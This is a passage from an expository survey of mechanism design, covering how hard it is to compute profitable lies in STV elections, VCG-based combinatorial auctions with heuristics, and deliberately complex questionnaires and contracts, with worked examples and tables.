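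The two programs were compared on random votes with as many voters as candidates, using an ordinary desktop computer of the time. In each step, a program examines one position in the count.

| Voters and candidates | Average steps, earlier method | Average steps, Walsh's method | Average time, earlier method | Average time, Walsh's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of each | 59 | 13 | 0.03 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
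| 32 of each | 570 | 55 | 0.6 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 14,676 | 963 | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 8.4 million | 159,221 | 109 minutes | 3 minutes |

At the worst-case growth of 62% per candidate, searching for a manipulation with 128 candidates would take more than 10²⁶ steps. When Walsh kept the number of voters fixed and added candidates, the search grew by only about 0.8% per candidate. When voters and candidates increased together, as in the table, it grew by 8 or 9% for each additional pair. This growth is still exponential, so computing a manipulation might be infeasible in STV elections with thousands of voters and candidates, but such elections are rare.

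The voter had a good chance of electing the chosen candidate only when there were few voters and few candidates. The search took a lot of computation only when there were many of both, and the voter then had almost no chance of changing the result by lying.

Random votes are unrealistic, so Walsh also used a model in which voters tend to copy one another. The search then grew by only about 0.1% per candidate. He also ran tests on real votes from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft, and from a University of California, Irvine, committee that ranked job applicants. Manipulation was easy to find or rule out in both. But to create larger elections, Walsh had to reuse the same few ballots and duplicate candidates, so these tests are weaker evidence about large real elections than their size suggests.

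Coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time when their size was near the square root of the number of other voters. The search was easier for larger coalitions and hardest for small ones with little chance of success. Walsh did not test coalitions whose members vote differently, which could succeed more often but face a harder problem.

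Coleman and Teague had found that a greedy rule of thumb fails in most random STV elections. Walsh's program succeeds because it can go back and try other possibilities, which is too tedious for most voters but easy for a computer. Because the program always finds a winning ballot if there is one, a more capable manipulator with the same information could only find it sooner. In elections of this size, STV resists a single manipulator with a computer because one vote seldom matters and nobody knows all the other votes.

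### Learning to manipulate from polls

Real voters usually have only polls to tell them how others will vote. According to *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026), calculating the best ballot exactly from the probabilities of other people's votes is #P-hard, but a voter who only wants the best worst-case result can often find a suitable ballot quickly. The paper leaves open how well such shortcuts approximate the exact answer.

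Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, tested whether neural networks could learn to manipulate from partial information. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 different sizes, each for a particular voting rule, a particular kind of information, and a fixed number of voters and candidates. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates along with one of six kinds of information:

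- how many voters rank each candidate first
- the order of the candidates by first places
- who beats whom head to head
- the margins of those victories
- the order of the margins by size
- who would win if everybody voted sincerely

The network then chose one of the possible ballots (720 with six candidates). During training it learned which ballots would have been best in sample elections. Holliday and colleagues measured the voter's average gain over voting sincerely, as a share of the utility difference between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every vote and always picks the best ballot.

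Three of the eight rules were plurality, Borda and instant runoff (single-winner STV). The other five always elect a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one. They were minimax (another name for maximin), Black's rule, Nanson's rule, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. Black's rule uses Borda when no candidate beats all the others, and Nanson's repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Split Cycle resolves cycles by ignoring the narrowest victory in each, and Stable Voting is a variant that produces fewer ties.

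Borda and plurality were both highly manipulable. When votes were random or clustered around a common ranking, sufficiently large networks could profit under all eight rules by knowing only who beats whom. Knowing the exact margins added little except under Borda and Black's rule. First-place counts were much less useful, and with six candidates they let networks profit clearly only under plurality.

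Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant overall. In one set of elections, Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates on a plane and had voters prefer closer candidates. In these elections, even the best networks gained nothing from insincere voting under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, and some did worse than they would have with sincere votes.

Worst-case hardness did not predict these results well. Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but networks learned to gain by manipulating it when votes were random or clustered. Six candidates may be too few for the hardness to matter, although the networks' gains fell as a share of the ideal manipulator's when the number of candidates rose from three to six.

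Manipulability also depended on whether the number of voters was odd or even. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because head-to-head ties are possible only with an even number. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) finds a similar effect for coalitions in very large elections. In one case under Copeland's rule with four candidates, manipulation can succeed if the number of voters is even and a tie earns less than a win, but it always fails if the number is odd and a suitable tie-breaking rule is used.

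If a network fails to gain by manipulating with a given poll, a better manipulator might still succeed with the same poll. The ideal manipulator's results can't show whether one would, because it knows every vote. A better benchmark would be the result of using each poll as well as possible, which lies between the network's result and the ideal manipulator's. For some polls, a computer could estimate this without any training by generating random elections, keeping those in which the candidates' order by first-place votes matches the poll, and finding which ballot does best on average.

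Instant runoff resisted the networks well, but an ideal manipulator gains considerably more under it than under minimax or Split Cycle. This suggests that its resistance depends more on voters' ignorance and would weaken if manipulators had better polls or made better use of them. Even networks that knew only the sincere winner achieved 30 to 40% of the ideal gain under instant runoff, whereas under minimax and Split Cycle they gained almost nothing or lost. A single voter has less to gain under minimax and Split Cycle, however capable that voter is. But Holliday and colleagues tested only one manipulator at a time and assumed that everyone else voted sincerely, so their results may not hold if several voters manipulate at once.

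## Auctions that rely on bidders being unable to improve on the truth

Unlike voting rules, auctions can use payments. In the committee example, a charge equal to the colleague's loss made the lie unprofitable. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which combines work published between 1961 and 1973, applies the same idea to any number of participants by charging each one for the harm their presence does to the others. But the rule makes honesty optimal only if the auctioneer finds the best allocation, which can be NP-hard in large auctions.

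### Charging bidders for the harm they cause

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets people bid for bundles. This is useful if, for example, a radio licence for one region is worth more to a company that also holds the licence for a neighbouring region. In a VCG auction, bidders declare what each bundle is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total declared value.

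Let *v*ᵢ(*o*) be the true value of outcome *o* to bidder *i*, and let *W*(*o*) be the total value that the other bidders declare for it. Let *C*ᵢ be the total that the others would have received if bidder *i* had stayed away. Bidder *i* pays *C*ᵢ − *W*(*o*), which leaves a utility of

*v*ᵢ(*o*) + *W*(*o*) − *C*ᵢ.

Bidder *i* can't influence *C*ᵢ, and so wants the outcome with the highest sum of the first two terms. If bidder *i* is honest, the auctioneer maximizes this sum. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, assuming that bidders already know their own values. With a single item, the rule is the second-price auction.

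### When a heuristic picks the winners

Ten bidders can divide twenty items among themselves in 10²⁰ ways. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle, as Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham show in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. An auctioneer may therefore use a heuristic, a fast method that often finds a good allocation but not always the best one. A simple greedy heuristic goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one that shares no items with those already accepted.

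Suppose one bidder offers 10 for items A and B together, a second offers 6 for A, and a third offers 6 for B. The greedy heuristic gives both items to the first bidder. If the bids are honest, welfare is 10, but selling the items separately would raise it to 12.

The second bidder can do better by bidding 11. The heuristic then accepts this bid first, rejects the first bidder's overlapping bid, and sells B to the third bidder. The others now receive a total of 6, compared with 10 if the second bidder were absent. The second bidder therefore pays 4 for an item worth 6 and gains 2. This equals the increase in welfare because *C*ᵢ is fixed, so any change in total welfare changes the bidder's utility by the same amount.

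A truthful bidder can also lose money. The first bidder wins a bundle worth 10 but pays 12, because the heuristic would have found the better allocation if that bidder had not taken part. Lehmann and colleagues describe the same problem under a greedy heuristic that ranks bids by price per item.

But lying is a gamble. If the third bidder values B at only 3, the second bidder's false bid lowers welfare from 10 to 9, and the second bidder pays 7 for an item worth 6. Lies can also do more harm in combination. If the third bidder values B at only 1 and both small bidders bid 11, each wins an item for nothing, and welfare falls to 7. (An exact VCG auction has this last weakness too.)

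### Better heuristics and other payments

Replacing the greedy heuristic with another one seldom helps. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2007) prove that VCG payments are truthful only if the heuristic, ties aside, always chooses the best of the allocations it could produce for any set of bids. The greedy heuristic fails this condition because it would sell A and B separately if the first bidder offered 5, but not when that bidder offers 10, even though selling them separately would still be better.

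One heuristic that passes this test sells everything as a single lot to whoever values the whole lot most. If only the second and third bidders take part, one of them gets both items, and the other goes without an item that nobody else wants. Nisan and Ronen show that every truthful auction of this kind has the same defect unless it always finds the best allocation. If it doesn't, there is some allocation that it never produces. When each bidder wants exactly the items they would get in that allocation, their wishes don't conflict, yet at least one of them goes without an item that only they want.

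A different payment rule can make the greedy auction truthful for bidders who want only one bundle. Lehmann and colleagues charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example, the first bidder would pay 6, and a second bidder who bid 11 would have to pay 10 for A. The lie is then no longer profitable, but welfare stays at 10.

The method fails when bidders want more than one bundle. Suppose one bidder offers 12 for A, and another values A at 10, B at 10 and the pair at 30. If the heuristic ranks bids by price per item, the second bidder wins both items by bidding honestly, pays 24 and gains 6. If the second bidder instead lowers the bid for the pair to 23, they lose A but get B for nothing and gain 10. Lehmann and colleagues report that no payment rule can make their greedy heuristic truthful for such bidders.

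### A second chance

When the other bids are fixed, a bidder gains from a lie only if it leads to an allocation with a higher total of the bidder's true value and the others' declared values. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism lets bidders propose such improvements without lying.

The auctioneer publishes the heuristic. Each bidder then submits a valuation and an appeal function, a program that reads everybody's declared valuations and proposes different inputs for the heuristic. An appeal may change any bidder's valuation, not just the submitter's. The auctioneer runs the heuristic on the declared valuations and on each proposal, and keeps the allocation with the highest total declared value. Payments follow the VCG formula. The auctioneer also sets a time limit for each appeal to keep the process manageable.

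In the example, the second bidder can declare the true value of 6 and submit an appeal that replaces it with 11. The heuristic produces allocations worth 10 and 12, and the auctioneer keeps the one worth 12. In the table, *C*ᵢ is taken to be the total from running the heuristic without bidder *i*.

| Bidder | Honest bids, no appeal | Second bidder bids 11 | Honest bids and an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
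| First (A and B, worth 10) | Wins both, pays 12, loses 2 | Wins nothing, pays 0 | Wins nothing, pays 0 |
| Second (A, worth 6) | Wins nothing, pays 0 | Wins A, pays 4, gains 2 | Wins A, pays 4, gains 2 |
| Third (B, worth 6) | Wins nothing, pays 0 | Wins B, pays 0, gains 6 | Wins B, pays 4, gains 2 |
| Welfare | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The second bidder gains as much from the appeal as from the lie, without the risk. If the third bidder values B at only 3, the auctioneer compares 9 with 10 and ignores the appeal, so the second bidder loses nothing. Even the first bidder would benefit from submitting this appeal, since losing the bundle is better than paying 12 for it.

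Nisan and Ronen also describe a version in which honest bidders never lose money. The auctioneer runs the heuristic again with each bidder left out in turn and adds the resulting allocations to the candidates. In this small example, leaving out the first bidder is enough to find the better allocation, so nobody needs to appeal.

### Feasible truthfulness

Honesty is still not a dominant strategy in the second-chance mechanism, because there may be a better input that neither the heuristic nor any appeal finds. Nisan and Ronen therefore use a weaker standard that depends on what bidders can work out.

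They describe a bidder's knowledge by a revision function *b*. For some combinations *a* of the other bidders' actions, *b*(*a*) is what the bidder would do if they knew that the others were doing *a*. For all other combinations, the bidder knows of nothing better than their present choice. An action *x* is feasibly dominant if

*u*(*x*, *a*) ≥ *u*(*b*(*a*), *a*)

for every *a* to which *b* gives an answer. In other words, the bidder can't name any situation in which they know a better action. Nisan and Ronen compare this to a contest between chess programs. Nobody can compute perfect play, but a player may be unable to name any opposing program against which they would rather have entered a different one. An action is feasibly truthful if it is feasibly dominant and the declared valuation is honest.

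Suppose the heuristic takes at most *T* steps. Nisan and Ronen prove that a bidder has a feasibly truthful action under three conditions:

- The bidder's revision function takes at most *T* steps, and so does any appeal that it recommends.
- The revision function covers only situations in which the other bidders submit no appeals.
- The time limit for appeals is at least a certain constant multiple of *T*.

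The proof puts the revision function inside the appeal. The bidder declares the truth, and the appeal uses the others' declarations to compute the lie that the revision function would output, then tests it. If the revision function would have paired the lie with another appeal, the first appeal tests that one too. The auctioneer then uses the bidder's true values to choose among the allocation from honest declarations and every allocation that the lie could have produced. The result can't be worse for the bidder than lying.

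The second condition is awkward for a mechanism that invites appeals. Nisan and Ronen defend it by pointing out that the possible appeals are so many and so varied that a bidder could hardly predict their effects. But they also expect software tools to help bidders write appeals, and if most bidders used the same few tools, their appeals would be easier to predict.

A second theorem relaxes this condition but requires more time. If the heuristic and the revision function each take on the order of *n*² steps for *n* bidders, and the bidder considers on the order of *n*² possible appeals, the time limit must be on the order of *n*⁴. For 100 bidders, that means roughly 100 million steps instead of 10,000.

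Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism and called for experiments to check whether bidders would be honest. They suggested that their argument might partly explain the relative success of some earlier auctions, in which bidders could improve a provisional allocation over several rounds.

### Bidders with better algorithms

A bidder who has a better algorithm than the heuristic can include it in an appeal if it runs within the time limit. Honesty remains feasibly dominant for that bidder, and welfare rises if everybody is honest. If one bidder's appeal always finds the best allocation for the declared values, nobody else can improve on it, so honesty becomes optimal for the others in the ordinary sense. Better algorithms therefore strengthen the mechanism, but they weaken a voting rule that depends on voters being unable to find lies that benefit them.

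If an algorithm exceeds the time limit, the bidder may later discover a better response to the others' declarations, so no honest action may be feasibly dominant. This alone is not a reason to lie, because bidders must choose their lies before they see the other declarations, and an appeal that substitutes a lie already chosen takes almost no time. If nobody else appeals, telling the truth and submitting that appeal is at least as good as telling the lie.

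A bidder can gain by lying if the lie improves other bidders' appeals. Suppose a rival's program searches well only when each bidder declares a single bundle. A bidder who wants either of two bundles might gain by declaring only one, because the rival's program would find an allocation that neither bidder could find otherwise. Nisan and Ronen acknowledge this possibility and suggest letting bidders submit "meta-appeals" that change the inputs to other bidders' appeals.

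Better algorithms can also reduce the seller's revenue. With the charges used in the table, each extra unit of welfare raises every bidder's utility by one unit, so with *n* bidders, revenue falls by *n* − 1 units. In the example, the appeal raises welfare by 2 and lowers revenue from 12 to 8. This calculation is not from Nisan and Ronen, who leave several questions about payments open.

Revenue can become negative. Suppose a fourth bidder offers 6 for a third item, C, and the first bidder offers 10 for all three items. An appeal that leads to separate sales raises welfare from 10 to 18. Without any one of the three winners, the heuristic would have sold the bundle for 10, but the other two now receive items worth 12 to them in total. Each winner's payment is therefore 10 − 12 = −2, so the seller gives away all three items and pays the winners a total of 6. This can't happen in an exact VCG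 auction, because removing a bidder never lowers the best total available to the others. A designer could raise *C*ᵢ, which may depend on the other bidders' declarations and appeals, but honest bidders might then lose money by taking part.

### Making the profitable lie hard to find

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, respond to an earlier version of Nisan and Ronen's negative results by keeping the ordinary auction without appeals and trying, like the designers of voting rules, to make profitable lies hard to compute. They add two checks to any fast heuristic. The first accepts any remaining bids that still fit, and the second switches to the highest single bid if it exceeds the total value of the allocation. These checks take little time and never lower the total declared value. They show that finding a profitable lie is then NP-hard, even for a bidder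 who knows all the other bids and even if each bidder wants only one bundle.

Their proof relies on an indirect lie. Suppose each of the three original bidders now also needs an extra item: X for the first, Y for the second and Z for the third. A fourth bidder values A and B together at 11. If the fourth bidder bids honestly, they win A and B, pay 10 and gain 1. But they can instead bid 11 for X, which is worthless to them. This blocks the first bidder, so the second and third win items worth a total of 12 to them. Without the fourth bidder, the total would have been 10. The fourth bidder's payment is therefore 10 − 12 = −2, so they gain 2.

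To find such a lie, the fourth bidder has to know which bids to block, and therefore which of the original bids belong in a better allocation. Sanghvi and Parkes use this to turn any allocation problem into an auction where a profitable lie exists only if there is an allocation of a certain value, so the bidder faces the problem that the heuristic failed to solve.

As in the committee example, a successful lie doesn't hurt the designer if the other bidders are honest and the designer cares about welfare. But a failed lie can, and Sanghvi and Parkes assume that bidders tell the truth when they can't find a profitable lie. They also note that their result, like those for voting rules, covers only the worst case.

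Sanghvi and Parkes also consider bidders who bid under several names. Even an exact VCG auction is vulnerable to this, but they prove that finding a profitable set of false names is NP-hard. In their construction, one bidder wants all the items, and a rival values some groups of three at 1 and others at 2. The first bidder profits only by dividing all the items into groups that the rival values at 1 and bidding on each group under a separate name. There are more than a billion billion ways to divide 30 items into groups of three.

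This second result has limited practical use because the auctioneer must find the best allocation, a problem that is also NP-hard. If the auctioneer uses a heuristic instead, a bidder may be able to use some false names to mislead the heuristic, use another to correct the mistake, and collect a payment for the improvement.

### Guarantees without a single best strategy

Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov (2009), in *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, don't need bidders to be honest or to overlook a lie. They allow several reasonable strategies and guarantee a certain level of welfare whichever of these the bidders choose. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the bidder's type and whatever the others do. Babaioff and colleagues require a set of strategies with two properties:

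- Any combination of strategies from the set produces at least a certain share of the maximum welfare, and the auction runs fast.
- For any strategy outside the set, a bidder can quickly find one inside it that dominates it.

Their auction is for bidders who would accept any of several bundles and value them all equally. A company might need a connection between two cities, for example, and not care which route it gets. Every bidder starts with a bid of 1 and a claim to all the items. In each round, the auctioneer picks provisional winners. Bidders who were not already winning may narrow their claim to a smaller bundle, which can help them win at their present bid. Those who still lose must double their bid or retire. When all remaining bidders are winners, each gets the bundle they last claimed and pays their last bid.

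Suppose the company values a connection at 100 and currently bids 32. It can commit to a northern route that is still free, or wait and perhaps have to bid 64. Committing is cheaper if nobody else wants the northern route, but waiting is better if a rival later takes that route and a southern one becomes available. Since neither choice is best in both cases, the company has no dominant strategy.

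Some choices are clearly bad, however. The company can't profitably double a bid of 64 to 128, so if it will lose at 64 unless it commits to a route, committing to any suitable free route can't hurt it and may let it win. The welfare guarantee requires only that bidders make such commitments, never bid more than their value, and don't retire while they could still double their bid without exceeding that value.

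If there are *m* items and the highest value is *v*, the auction achieves at least the maximum welfare divided by a number on the order of √*m* × (log *v*)². For the best truthful auction without randomization known at the time, the divisor was on the order of *m*/√(log *m*). The new divisor grows more slowly as *m* increases, but if the highest value is 1,000, it is smaller only above about 170,000 items, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

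The guarantee doesn't depend on knowing the distribution of values or on limits to bidders' computing power. Bidders who compute better may choose more profitable strategies, but welfare can't fall below the guaranteed level if they avoid dominated ones. Bidders with little computing power only need to recognize dominated strategies. A company looking for a connection does this by checking whether a short enough route is still free.

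## Questionnaires and contracts too complex to game

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of lying by the number of steps a program would need to find a lie. Some economists instead describe how a person looks for a lie, then write rules that defeat that kind of search.

Papers on these mechanisms often study screening problems. An official wants to accept applicants who meet certain conditions and reject the rest, but can't check what applicants say about themselves, and every applicant wants to be accepted. Without evidence or payments, a truthful mechanism can't tell qualified applicants from the rest, because it has to give everyone the same chance of acceptance. If one report gave a better chance than another, every applicant would submit it.

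### A circle of lies

Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, assume that liars start from the truth. The official publishes rules of the form "if you give certain answers to these questions, you must give a certain answer to another". Applicants check whether their true answers satisfy all the rules. If not, they pick a rule that their true answers break, change the answer it dictates, and check again. They may also follow several broken rules at once. If the new answers fail too, they go back to the truth and try another broken rule. When they run out of broken rules, they answer honestly.

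In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, applicants state whether their attitude to each of three scenarios is positive or negative. The official wants people whose three attitudes are the same. Three sets of rules accept exactly the same answers, but the applicants who manage to satisfy them differ from one set to another.

| Rules | Who can pass |
|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first | Everybody |
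| The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second | Everybody except + − − and − + + |
| With the questions arranged in a circle, whenever an answer differs from the one before it, the next answer must match it | Only + + + and − − − |

Under the circular rules, an applicant whose true answers are + − − has a first answer that differs from the third, which comes before it in the circle. The second answer must therefore match the first. Changing it gives + + −, which also fails, because the third answer now differs from the second and the first doesn't match the third. An applicant who really holds + + − would change the first answer and get − + −, which fails as well. All six inconsistent sets of answers form a loop:

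+ − − → + + − → − + − → − + + → − − + → + − + → + − −

Whichever of these an applicant starts from, the suggested lie is another one that fails.

Two sets of answers are linked if they differ in a single answer. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that rules can let all deserving applicants pass honestly and stop all others if and only if every connected group of unacceptable sets contains a loop. With at least three yes-or-no questions, this condition always holds if there are fewer acceptable sets than questions.

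If an applicant needs at least two yeses out of three, the unacceptable sets of answers are three noes and the three sets with a single yes. These contain no loop, so some undeserving applicants would get through. Three noes must break a rule that requires a yes to one of the questions. A single yes to that question must also break a rule. The second rule can't require changing that yes back to a no, because it would contradict the first, so it requires a second yes, which is enough to pass.

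The official can still separate the applicants by requiring more yeses than necessary. Suppose the rules accept only three yeses and spell out case by case which answer has to change. Applicants with two yeses change their one no and pass. Applicants with one yes change one answer, still fall short, and go back to the truth. The official accepts the right people, but most of them have to lie. The revelation principle fails in this model because the program from its proof would add the missing yes for applicants who report two. Two yeses would then be enough, and applicants with one could pass by changing a single answer.

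Glazer and Rubinstein tested the model online with people who had taken a game theory course. Participants first answered three questions about their bedtime, their taste in cake and their date of birth. They then saw six rules and said how they would answer if they wanted to enter a lottery and nobody could check their answers. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied the rules.

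In one version, successful participants took a median of 125 seconds if their original answers satisfied the rules, but 317 seconds if the model predicted that they would fail. Of those predicted to fail, 36%, 45% and 34% still passed in the three versions, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

At such rates, the official gains little from screening. Suppose 30% of applicants are deserving, and the official gains 1 by accepting one of them and loses 1 by accepting anybody else. The official would gain 0.3 per applicant with perfect screening and 0 by rejecting everybody. In the version designed for honest applicants, 81% of the deserving participants and 34% of the others passed, which would bring the official 0.3 × 0.81 − 0.7 × 0.34, or about 0.005 per applicant. If everybody passed, the official would lose 0.4 per applicant.

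A fully rational applicant always passes, since three questions have only eight combinations of answers to try. Glazer and Rubinstein have in mind people with little time and no expert advice, such as a suspect under interrogation or a patient trying to get a prescription.

### Answers that seem unrelated

In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) describe a different kind of liar, who ignores the truth and tries to imitate people who were accepted. These liars have never seen a complete set of accepted answers, but they have noticed patterns. A liar of rank 0 notices only answers that all accepted people share. A liar of rank 1 also notices when one answer determines another, and a liar of rank *d* notices when *d* answers together determine another. Someone trying to sneak into a party might notice that all the guests wear military uniforms (rank 0), or that everyone in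 a white uniform also wears a navy emblem (rank 1).

The liar picks at random among all the sets of answers that fit the patterns, so the chance of success is the number of accepted sets divided by the number that fit.

For example, an official wants scholars who are interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. If the official asks about each field directly, accepted scholars say yes to at least two of the three questions. A liar of rank 1 notices that every accepted scholar who says no to one field says yes to the other two. Only the four accepted sets of answers fit this pattern, so the liar always passes.

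The official could instead ask whether scholars know three particular books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economics and history. In the model, scholars know a book if and only if they are interested in both of its fields. Those interested in all three fields know all three books, those interested in two know one, and everyone else knows none. Honest scholars get the same result as before. But among accepted scholars who know a given book, some know any other given book and some don't. A liar of rank 1 therefore sees no pattern, answers at random, and is accepted with probability 1/2, since four of the eight possible sets of answers are accepted.

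Four further questions make lying harder. For each one, only one kind of acceptable scholar says yes, such as those interested in law and economics but not history. A liar of rank 1 who says yes to one of these questions can work out all the other answers. One who says no to all four can answer the book questions in eight ways, all of them wrong. So twelve sets of answers fit, and four of them are accepted. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no questionnaire does better against liars of rank 1 when there are four acceptable profiles.

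| Questionnaire | Rank 0 passes | Rank 1 passes | Rank 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct questions | 1/2 | Always | Always |
| Three book questions | 1/2 | 1/2 | Always |
| Seven questions | 1/32 | 1/3 | Always |

Their main theorem is that, for liars of any fixed rank, the official can push the chance of a successful lie towards zero as the number of acceptable profiles grows, while still treating every honest applicant correctly. A construction simpler than theirs, which works only against ranks 0 and 1, shows how extremely fast this chance falls. Each question asks whether the applicant's profile is in a certain half of the acceptable profiles, and every half includes the same fixed profile. Any two questions can then have any combination of answers, so a liar of rank 1 sees no pattern.

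| Acceptable profiles | Questions | Chance that a liar of rank 1 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 in 171 |
| 8 | 35 | 1 in 4.3 billion |

But a liar of rank 2 passes all of these questionnaires every time. Some pairs of questions have only the fixed profile in common. Answering yes to both questions in such a pair fits only that profile, and answering no to both fits only one other, so either way the liar can fill in all the remaining answers. The liar must give the same answer to both questions in at least one such pair, because these pairs form loops with an odd number of questions, and answers can't alternate between yes and no all the way around an odd loop.

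An official who expects liars of rank 2 can design a different questionnaire, but it requires more acceptable profiles. With eight acceptable profiles, a four-question version reduces these liars' chance of success to 1 in 2. No questionnaire helps if a liar's rank is at least the number of acceptable profiles minus one.

A liar who had a copy of even one accepted form would always pass. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that liars don't think about what the questions are for. Anyone who realized that the official wanted scholars with several interests could answer as such a scholar would. The book questions help hide the purpose, but a job advertisement that mentioned interdisciplinary research would reveal it.

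### Contracts split into clauses

Jakobsen's *A Model of Complex Contracts* (2020) applies a similar idea to rules with many possible outcomes. The designer commits to a rule but describes it in clauses that each give only part of the information. The participant can combine at most *K* clauses at a time.

The following example is not Jakobsen's. A firm has an early, a late, a weekend and a night shift. All employees like the early shift best and the late shift second best. Some dislike nights most and others dislike weekends most. The firm asks each employee which of the two they dislike more. It wants to give the weekend shift to those who dislike nights more and the late shift to those who dislike weekends more. If employees understood this rule, those who dislike nights more would claim to dislike weekends more.

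The firm therefore writes eight clauses. Each one states that employees never get the night shift if they report disliking nights, or the weekend shift if they report disliking weekends. Each also states that one particular combination of shifts is not the rule, and together the clauses exclude every combination but one.

| Shift after reporting "nights" | Early after "weekends" | Late after "weekends" | Night after "weekends" |
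|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
| Late | Clause 4 | Clause 5 | Clause 6 |
| Weekend | Clause 7 | The actual rule | Clause 8 |

In Jakobsen's model, people remember only which outcomes a single report can lead to. To learn that reporting "nights" never leads to the early shift, an employee must combine clauses 1, 2 and 3 at once. Someone who combines only clauses 1 and 2 learns that if reporting "nights" leads to the early shift, then reporting "weekends" leads to the night shift. They forget this conclusion because it connects two reports.

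An employee with a *K* of 1 or 2 therefore knows only that an honest report rules out the shift they dislike most and that a lie might lead to it. Jakobsen assumes that people expect the worst when they are unsure, so this employee reports honestly. An employee with a *K* of 3 can exclude the first row and then the second, and clauses 7 and 8 then leave only the actual rule. If that employee dislikes nights, they lie and get the late shift.

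Jakobsen proves that this kind of contract works for every *K* below some threshold. At or above the threshold, people understand the whole rule, and no contract can make them accept a rule they would otherwise manipulate. The designer can write the best contract without knowing *K*, but needs to know whether *K* is below the threshold to predict the result.

Even below the threshold, the designer can't achieve every outcome. Participants can walk away, so the contract has to guarantee each type that reporting honestly won't leave them worse off than leaving. Anyone who pretends to be that type gets the same guarantee, so the contract must offer them one at least as good for reporting honestly. In an earlier version of the paper, Jakobsen (2018) gives an example with three types and five outcomes, which allow 125 possible rules. Based on a count from the example's preferences, the designer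 can achieve 7 of these rules if participants are fully rational and 24 if they can combine at most five clauses. As the alternatives to taking part improve, the number of achievable rules and the threshold both tend to fall, and they never rise.

The designer can raise the threshold by adding reports that nobody needs. If the firm adds one such report that might lead to any of the four shifts, the contract grows from 8 clauses to 35 and the threshold rises from 3 to 9. With five such reports, the contract has 9,215 clauses and the threshold is 2,304.

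These large thresholds are misleading, because they depend on people forgetting most of what they work out. Jakobsen acknowledges that someone who retained every deduction could solve any puzzle of this kind, however few clauses they combined at a time. In the shift example, an employee could draw the table on paper and cross out one cell per clause. A simple program could do the same with 9,215 clauses almost instantly, because the work grows only in proportion to the contract's length. Unlike voting rules that are NP-hard to manipulate, these contracts don't pose a problem that is hard for computers even in the worst case.

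### When people reason differently

One objection is that each design relies on a single account of how people think. The circular rules work against applicants who start from their true answers, but not against those who try all eight combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein concede that their assumptions are "to some extent arbitrary" and present the model as a prototype.

Jakobsen has a better reply, because his contract still works under several departures from the model. A participant who gets tired after reading one clause already has the beliefs that make honesty optimal. With other attitudes to uncertainty, the designer can achieve a different set of rules, but still more than with fully rational participants. In the shift example, employees would also be honest if they considered the remaining shifts equally likely instead of expecting the worst. But these variations all make participants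 less thorough or less pessimistic, not better at remembering.

Li and Dworczak avoid the problem with a much less demanding approach, which classifies mechanisms by the skills that participants can do without. Participants in a strategyproof mechanism don't have to predict what others will do. In an obviously strategyproof one, they also don't have to think through hypothetical cases, and in a strongly obviously strategyproof one, they don't have to plan ahead either. A mechanism is simple for a group of people if they can find their best strategy with the skills they have.

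By this standard, a complex mechanism is reliably better only if the designer gains no matter how participants resolve their confusion. The voting menus described earlier meet this standard, even with fully rational voters. A simple mechanism is safer when some reasonable response to the confusion would leave the designer worse off, as in the sale of a single item. The questionnaires and contracts do not meet the standard, because a participant who figures them out gets what the designer wanted to prevent.

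### Gaining from confusion

Another objection is that the designer benefits from people's failure to understand their own interests. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) gives four reasons to prefer simplicity: participants don't have to trust the designer, they save mental effort, the strategically skilled don't gain an unfair advantage, and the designer can predict what people will do. Li and Dworczak's argument challenges only the last. In the shift example, the firm could state its rule in one sentence, but it writes eight clauses so that employees who dislike nights will accept weekends unless they can solve the puzzle.

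Honest applicants who face the 2014 questionnaires need to understand only the questions, and the official always treats them correctly, so the complexity harms only those who try to cheat. This is a good defense of the questionnaires, but it is weaker for the 2012 rules that require an exaggeration, because those rules turn away a deserving applicant who refuses to lie.

Jakobsen replies that complex contracts can also benefit both sides. An employer may want all employees to choose the medical insurance that suits them best, but the plans may be too detailed to explain simply. The employer can then try to write the clauses so that employees who understand only some of them still choose the right plan. This defence applies only when both sides want the same result, whereas the main theorem concerns designers who could explain the rule clearly but choose not to.

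Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, found that workers overlooked some features of a complex incentive contract and worked harder than fully rational workers would have. Even a small amount of opacity could change behaviour considerably, and how much workers overlooked depended partly on their cognitive abilities. The extra effort improved efficiency, but the workers would have chosen to do less if they had understood the contract, so the efficiency gain doesn't show that they were better off.

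## Where the revelation principle fails although participants compute well

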